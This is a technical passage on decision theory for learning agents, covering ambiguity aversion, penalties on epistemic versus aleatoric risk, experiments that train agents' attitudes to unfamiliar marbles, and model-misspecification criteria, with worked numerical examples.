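| Agent | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
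| Neutral, with a uniform prior over the unknown payoffs | Right | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with the same prior | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Ambiguity-averse | Right | Indifferent | Left | Left |

The ambiguity-averse agent uses the maxmin criterion and is otherwise risk-neutral. It differs from the risk-averse agent only in case B, where all the uncertainty comes from the draw.

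To train aversion to chance, Grau-Moya and colleagues made the environment respond to the agent's own estimates. At each step, it generated several possible outcomes and was more likely to select one that the agent considered bad. Agents trained this way mostly chose the certain box when tested with ordinary random draws. When the environment was more likely to select good outcomes instead, the agents became risk-seeking.

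Training an attitude to ambiguity took two stages. In the first, 20 agents learned separately to choose between boxes of red, white and green marbles. Their estimates were similar for these marbles but differed for colours they had never seen. In the second stage, another agent, called the top policy, learned to choose using only the average and standard deviation of the 20 estimates for each box. Its training also included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had not seen. The researchers trained different top policies with the blue marbles' reward set to −1, 0, 1 or 2.

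They then tested the combined agent with yellow marbles, which were new to every part of it. The more yellow marbles a box contained, the more the 20 agents disagreed. If blue marbles had given a reward of −1 in training, the combined agent chose the certain box more often as the number of yellow marbles rose. If the reward had been 1 or 2, it chose the box with yellow marbles more often. The same architecture became ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking depending on whether earlier unfamiliar things had turned out badly or well.

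A test in a small grid world gave similar results. The agents had 80 steps to collect marbles, including grey ones they had never seen. Agents with bad experiences of unfamiliar marbles picked up fewer grey ones than agents with good experiences. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, which they had learned were good, because avoiding both red and grey ones made the green ones harder to reach.

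How well learned caution works depends on the agent's experience in training. If unfamiliar situations were harmless then, the agent may learn to seek them out and keep doing so after deployment, where they could be dangerous.

It is also unclear whether the agent has learned an attitude or a belief. The top policy maximises its average reward, and a neutral agent that believed unfamiliar marbles usually pay −1 would avoid them too. A second bet that pays the opposite of whatever a yellow marble pays would help distinguish the two, as with Ellsberg's urns, but none of the five experiments in the paper includes such a bet. The top policy receives only the average and spread of the estimates, so if the 20 agents also disagreed about the opposite bet, it would probably refuse that bet too. It would then behave as if it were ambiguity-averse, even though it had only learned that blue marbles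 were bad.

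## Should an agent penalise epistemic risk more than aleatoric risk?

A designer who can choose φ has to decide whether it should be curved at all. The case for a straight φ rests on three premises:

- An agent can give probabilities to models just as it does to rolls of a die.
- Once it has done so, only the overall probability of each outcome should matter.
- Agents that break this rule behave in ways that look foolish by their own standards.

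All three premises have critics. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) challenge the last one in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, arguing that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs or aversion to information, which most economists would consider absurd.

### Can an agent always give probabilities to its models?

Symmetry suggests that the chance of drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn II is 1/2, the same as in urn I. You have no reason to expect more black balls than white ones, so any belief about the contents should treat the colours alike.

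Few real problems are this symmetric. Gilboa and Marinacci entered an imaginary man and woman, both 70-year-old smokers, into five online heart-disease risk calculators. The estimates ranged from 25% to 53% for the man and from 11% to 27% for the woman, even though there is plenty of data on heart disease.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites, when both words are unfamiliar. One half seems neutral, but so do equal weights on four cases (the first class contains the second, the second contains the first, they are disjoint, or they are logically independent), which give 1/4. Any number is consistent with Savage's axioms, and so is the belief of someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless and never changes their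 mind. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rational belief needs justification as well as coherence, and that the two can conflict. They suggest that a health official who can't justify any probability that a vaccine will kill might reasonably keep to standard practice or plan for the worst case, but admit that neither option is perfectly rational. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

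This objection supports sets of beliefs more than it supports a curved φ, because the smooth criterion also needs an exact μ. With φ(x) = √x and μ(θ₁) = 0.5, "always pull left" in the ten-round lever problem is worth 4.5, which is 0.5 below its mean. The policy is worth 3.4 if μ(θ₁) is 0.3 instead, and 5.8 if it is 0.7. An arbitrary choice of μ can therefore matter more than the shape of φ. Sets don't remove the problem, because the designer still has to choose their boundaries.

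### Do only the overall probabilities matter?

An agent that stays in one unknown environment has good reason to avoid epistemic risk, because the same error affects every step. But an ambiguity-neutral agent with a concave utility function u already accounts for this, so the repeated error doesn't justify a separate penalty.

Gilboa and colleagues also question the axioms behind neutrality, which they find less convincing when the theorist has to construct the states. In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, the states are the colours, and there are eight win-or-lose bets to compare. In the two-urn problem, the theorist has to construct states that each specify a draw from both urns, although the person will draw from only one and so never learns which state is true. Four bets are on offer, but Savage's theory requires preferences over 16.

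Learning agents are in a similar position, because they never see what their other policies would have earned. But as noted in the second section, a designer who writes μ into a program doesn't need to infer it from preferences. The objection also makes neutrality optional, but it isn't a reason to penalise epistemic risk rather than seek it.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he thinks a rational agent should aim for robustness, which is different from avoiding ambiguity. Robust choices depend on the options available, so he argues that they can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

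Minimising worst-case regret is one rule that behaves like this. Suppose policy X has expected returns of 8 and 2 in two models, and policy Y has 4 in both. X falls short of the better policy by at most 2 and Y by at most 4, so the agent picks X. Now add a policy Z with returns of 0 and 7. The largest shortfalls become 5 for X, 4 for Y and 8 for Z, so the agent switches to Y, even though it doesn't choose Z. The two sides disagree largely about whether this switch is sensible hedging or a mistake.

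### What does a departure cost?

A bet with known odds shows how an ambiguity-averse agent can avoid free information. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if coin A, which is fair, lands heads. Someone tosses coin A and coin B, whose bias is unknown, out of the agent's sight and will announce only whether they matched. With φ(x) = √x, the ticket is worth 0.5 before the announcement.

If the coins matched, the ticket pays exactly when coin B landed heads. The chance of a match is 1/2 whatever coin B's bias, so the agent learns nothing about the bias from the announcement and values the ticket at 0.444. If the coins differed, the ticket pays exactly when coin B landed tails, and the agent again values it at 0.444. An agent with a standing offer of 0.45 for its ticket would refuse before the announcement and accept after it, whatever it heard. If it foresaw this, it would pay up to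 0.05 to avoid hearing the announcement. A neutral agent values the ticket at 0.5 throughout.

The earlier section on planning described two ways to avoid such reversals. Both work here, but each has a drawback. An agent that applies φ at every step values the ticket at 0.444 from the start if it knows the announcement is coming. It is consistent, but it would sell a bet with known odds for too little. An agent that commits to keeping the ticket gets the full 0.5. People find commitment difficult, but a designer can commit an agent by training its policy once and freezing it. This isn't possible if the agent has to keep learning and replanning after deployment.

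Galeazzi and Rich ask the more practical question of whether incoherence harms an agent in the environment it actually faces. They simulated populations of agents that used different decision rules and reproduced according to their payoffs. The rules included expected utility, maxmin and two kinds of regret minimisation. Agents with sets of beliefs did better in games against others than in decisions they faced alone, and far better than expected-utility maximisers when the games rewarded coordination. This is evidence that such rules can help an agent, but the benefit came from interaction, so we can infer little from it about a robot alone in a maze.

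### Caution as a rule of thumb

A middle position is that an ideal agent would be neutral but a limited one may do better with some ambiguity aversion. The argument is most convincing when the agent faces opponents. Suppose a dealer knows coin B's bias and sells tickets on heads only when the coin favours tails. The bias is then somewhere between 0 and 1/2, and a ticket is worth 0.25 on average. A neutral agent will pay up to 0.5 for a ticket unless it considers the dealer's motives, in which case it will pay no more than 0.25.

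With an exponential φ and κ = 10, an agent that does not reason about the dealer pays at most 0.23, so its aversion substitutes for the missing reasoning. With φ(x) = √x it would pay up to 0.444, which is far too much. The rule of thumb also fails with honest sellers, since the agent with κ = 10 turns down a ticket priced at 0.3 that is worth 0.5.

An agent can also exploit its own errors, as when the actor in an actor-critic method learns to choose actions that the critic has overestimated. The right penalty on disagreement then depends on how large the errors are, and the designer should remove the penalty if a better estimator removes the errors.

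### Is the line between the two risks firm?

A separate penalty for epistemic risk makes sense only if the agent can tell which risks are epistemic. Marinacci, who helped develop the smooth criterion, thinks all uncertainty relevant to a decision is ultimately epistemic. In his view, physical chance is part of how a decision maker models the world, by treating an outcome as if it were a draw from an urn. He defends the two layers as a practical way to divide up a problem.

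This has an awkward consequence for any agent with κ ≠ 0. Suppose a robot must choose once between going through a gate, which returns 10 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, and taking a longer route, which always returns 4. Its designer gives it one model, in which the gate is open with probability 1/2. The designer then learns that a controller sets the gate each morning from a random seed, and replaces the model with two equally likely ones, "open today" and "closed today". The robot still can't see the gate before it chooses.

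With φ(x) = √x and a linear u, going through the gate is worth 5 under the first description and 2.5 under the second. The robot so described switches to the long way round, although the odds, the payoffs and everything it can observe are the same. The two descriptions correspond to actions C and E from the third section, but here they describe a single action. An ambiguity-neutral robot makes the same choice under both descriptions, however risk-averse it is.

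Adding detail to the models can never reduce the epistemic share of the variance. If the designer continues until each model fixes the outcome completely, no chance remains within any model and the smooth criterion becomes

V(π) = E[φ(u(G))]

This is ordinary expected utility, with Marinacci's v as the utility function. With only one model, the agent maximises expected utility with u instead. It has separate attitudes to epistemic and aleatoric risk only at the levels of description in between, so whoever chooses the level also decides how much φ affects the agent's choices.

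One natural way to separate ignorance from chance is by whether the agent could reduce its uncertainty by learning more. The robot should count the gate as chance if the controller draws a new seed each morning, because yesterday's gate is then no guide to today's, but as ignorance if the gate is stuck in one position. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that even this distinction depends on the agent. The paper defines uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from its best action. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a prediction, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty is expected to fall with unlimited data, which depends on the loss, the learning method and how the agent collects data.

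With squared error, the reducible part of the uncertainty about coin B is the usual epistemic variance of 1/12 if the agent keeps tossing the coin, and zero if its policy is never to toss it. So an agent that avoids coin B because the uncertainty is epistemic has, by this definition, no epistemic uncertainty to penalise.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also criticise the usual entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty. In simple simulations with exact Bayesian updating, it was often a poor estimate of how far a model's uncertainty would eventually fall, but a better estimate of how much information the next observation would provide about the model's parameters. The formula may therefore suit an exploration bonus better than a penalty meant to cover all of the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

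Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and show that some contradict each other. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the possible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, because only two remain. Penalising epistemic uncertainty could therefore make the agent avoid this coin more or less than coin B, depending on the definition.

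Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If an agent fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data it has. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others disagree because a curve could. Under the first definition, an ambiguity-averse agent limited to straight lines would treat the error from its poor choice of model as harmless noise.

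Estimates of the two uncertainties are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. If that holds for a learning agent, penalising one kind of uncertainty largely penalises the other too, so the designer can't set the agent's attitudes to the two independently. Kirchhof and colleagues still think the terms are useful in training, especially for choosing which data to collect, as long as researchers say exactly what they mean by them.

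### What if none of the models is true?

Every criterion so far except the infra-Bayesian one assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. For a learned agent, that is almost never true. Suppose an agent considers only two biases for a coin, 0.3 and 0.7, and the true bias is 0.6. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, it favours 0.7 by about 23 million to one. Its epistemic variance is practically zero, so κ no longer has any effect, and it values the next toss at 0.7 when the correct value is 0.6.

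Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, add a third layer for this problem. They call the models that the decision maker has reasons to consider "structured". All other probability distributions are "unstructured", and they matter only as ways in which the structured models could be wrong. For a learning agent, the version that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence can be written as

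V(π) = min over p of [ E_p[u(G)] + (1/ξ) · min over θ in Θ of KL(p ‖ P_θ) ]

where P_θ is the distribution of returns under θ and π. The agent imagines a worse distribution p, but the further p lies from the nearest model in Θ, the less it counts. The number ξ measures the fear of misspecification. As ξ falls to 0, the agent trusts its models completely and the formula becomes the maxmin criterion. An equivalent formula avoids the search over p:

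V(π) = min over θ in Θ of −(1/ξ) · log E[e^(−ξu(G)) | θ, π]

The minimum over θ comes from an axiom called caution, under which the decision maker takes a sure option unless the uncertain one is better under every structured model, after allowing for error. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider dropping this axiom, so that the models' values can be combined in other ways, such as an average weighted by μ. The table applies the minimum and the weighted average to actions E and C, with a linear u.

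| Fear of misspecification, ξ | E, worst model | C, worst model | E, average over μ | C, average over μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.80 | 5 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.69 |

Fear of misspecification lowers the value of C, whose risk is entirely aleatoric, because an agent that distrusts its models has to doubt the even odds they give for C. For small ξ, the formula subtracts roughly ξ/2 times the variance within each model. So an agent may penalise risk that looks aleatoric because it suspects that some of it comes from ignorance it has failed to model.

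If the agent averages over μ, it prefers E to C and is ambiguity-seeking by the earlier test. If it first applies an exponential φ with curvature κ to the models' values, then for small bets it penalises epistemic variance at κ/2 and aleatoric variance at ξ/2. When κ = ξ, the criterion is exactly expected utility with an exponential utility function, which is ambiguity-neutral. On this reading, the agent should penalise epistemic risk more heavily only if it distrusts its weights on the models more than the models themselves, and in a small ensemble of neural networks neither the weights nor the models deserve much trust.

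In the biased coin example, ξ = 1 lowers the value of the next toss from 0.70 to 0.58, just below the true 0.6. Unlike the penalty from κ, this correction doesn't fade as the belief settles on a model, whether that model is right or wrong, so an agent with the right model will keep undervaluing the toss.

The criterion also gives no protection against outcomes that every model in Θ rules out, because the penalty is infinite for any p that allows one. No value of ξ protects against a crash if the car's only model gives it zero probability, just as the CVaR agent in the previous section drove into hazards where it had no crashes on record. The criterion doesn't settle how to plan over time either. In their investment example, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have the investor commit to a whole plan at the start to avoid questions of dynamic consistency.

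None of these penalties can detect that a model is wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a model's own uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether we can trust it, and they recommend checking its predictions against outside data. The agent with two possible biases is almost certain that the bias is 0.7, which predicts about 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. If it counts only 600, the result is nearly seven standard deviations below the prediction, so the designer should add more models before adjusting κ or ξ.
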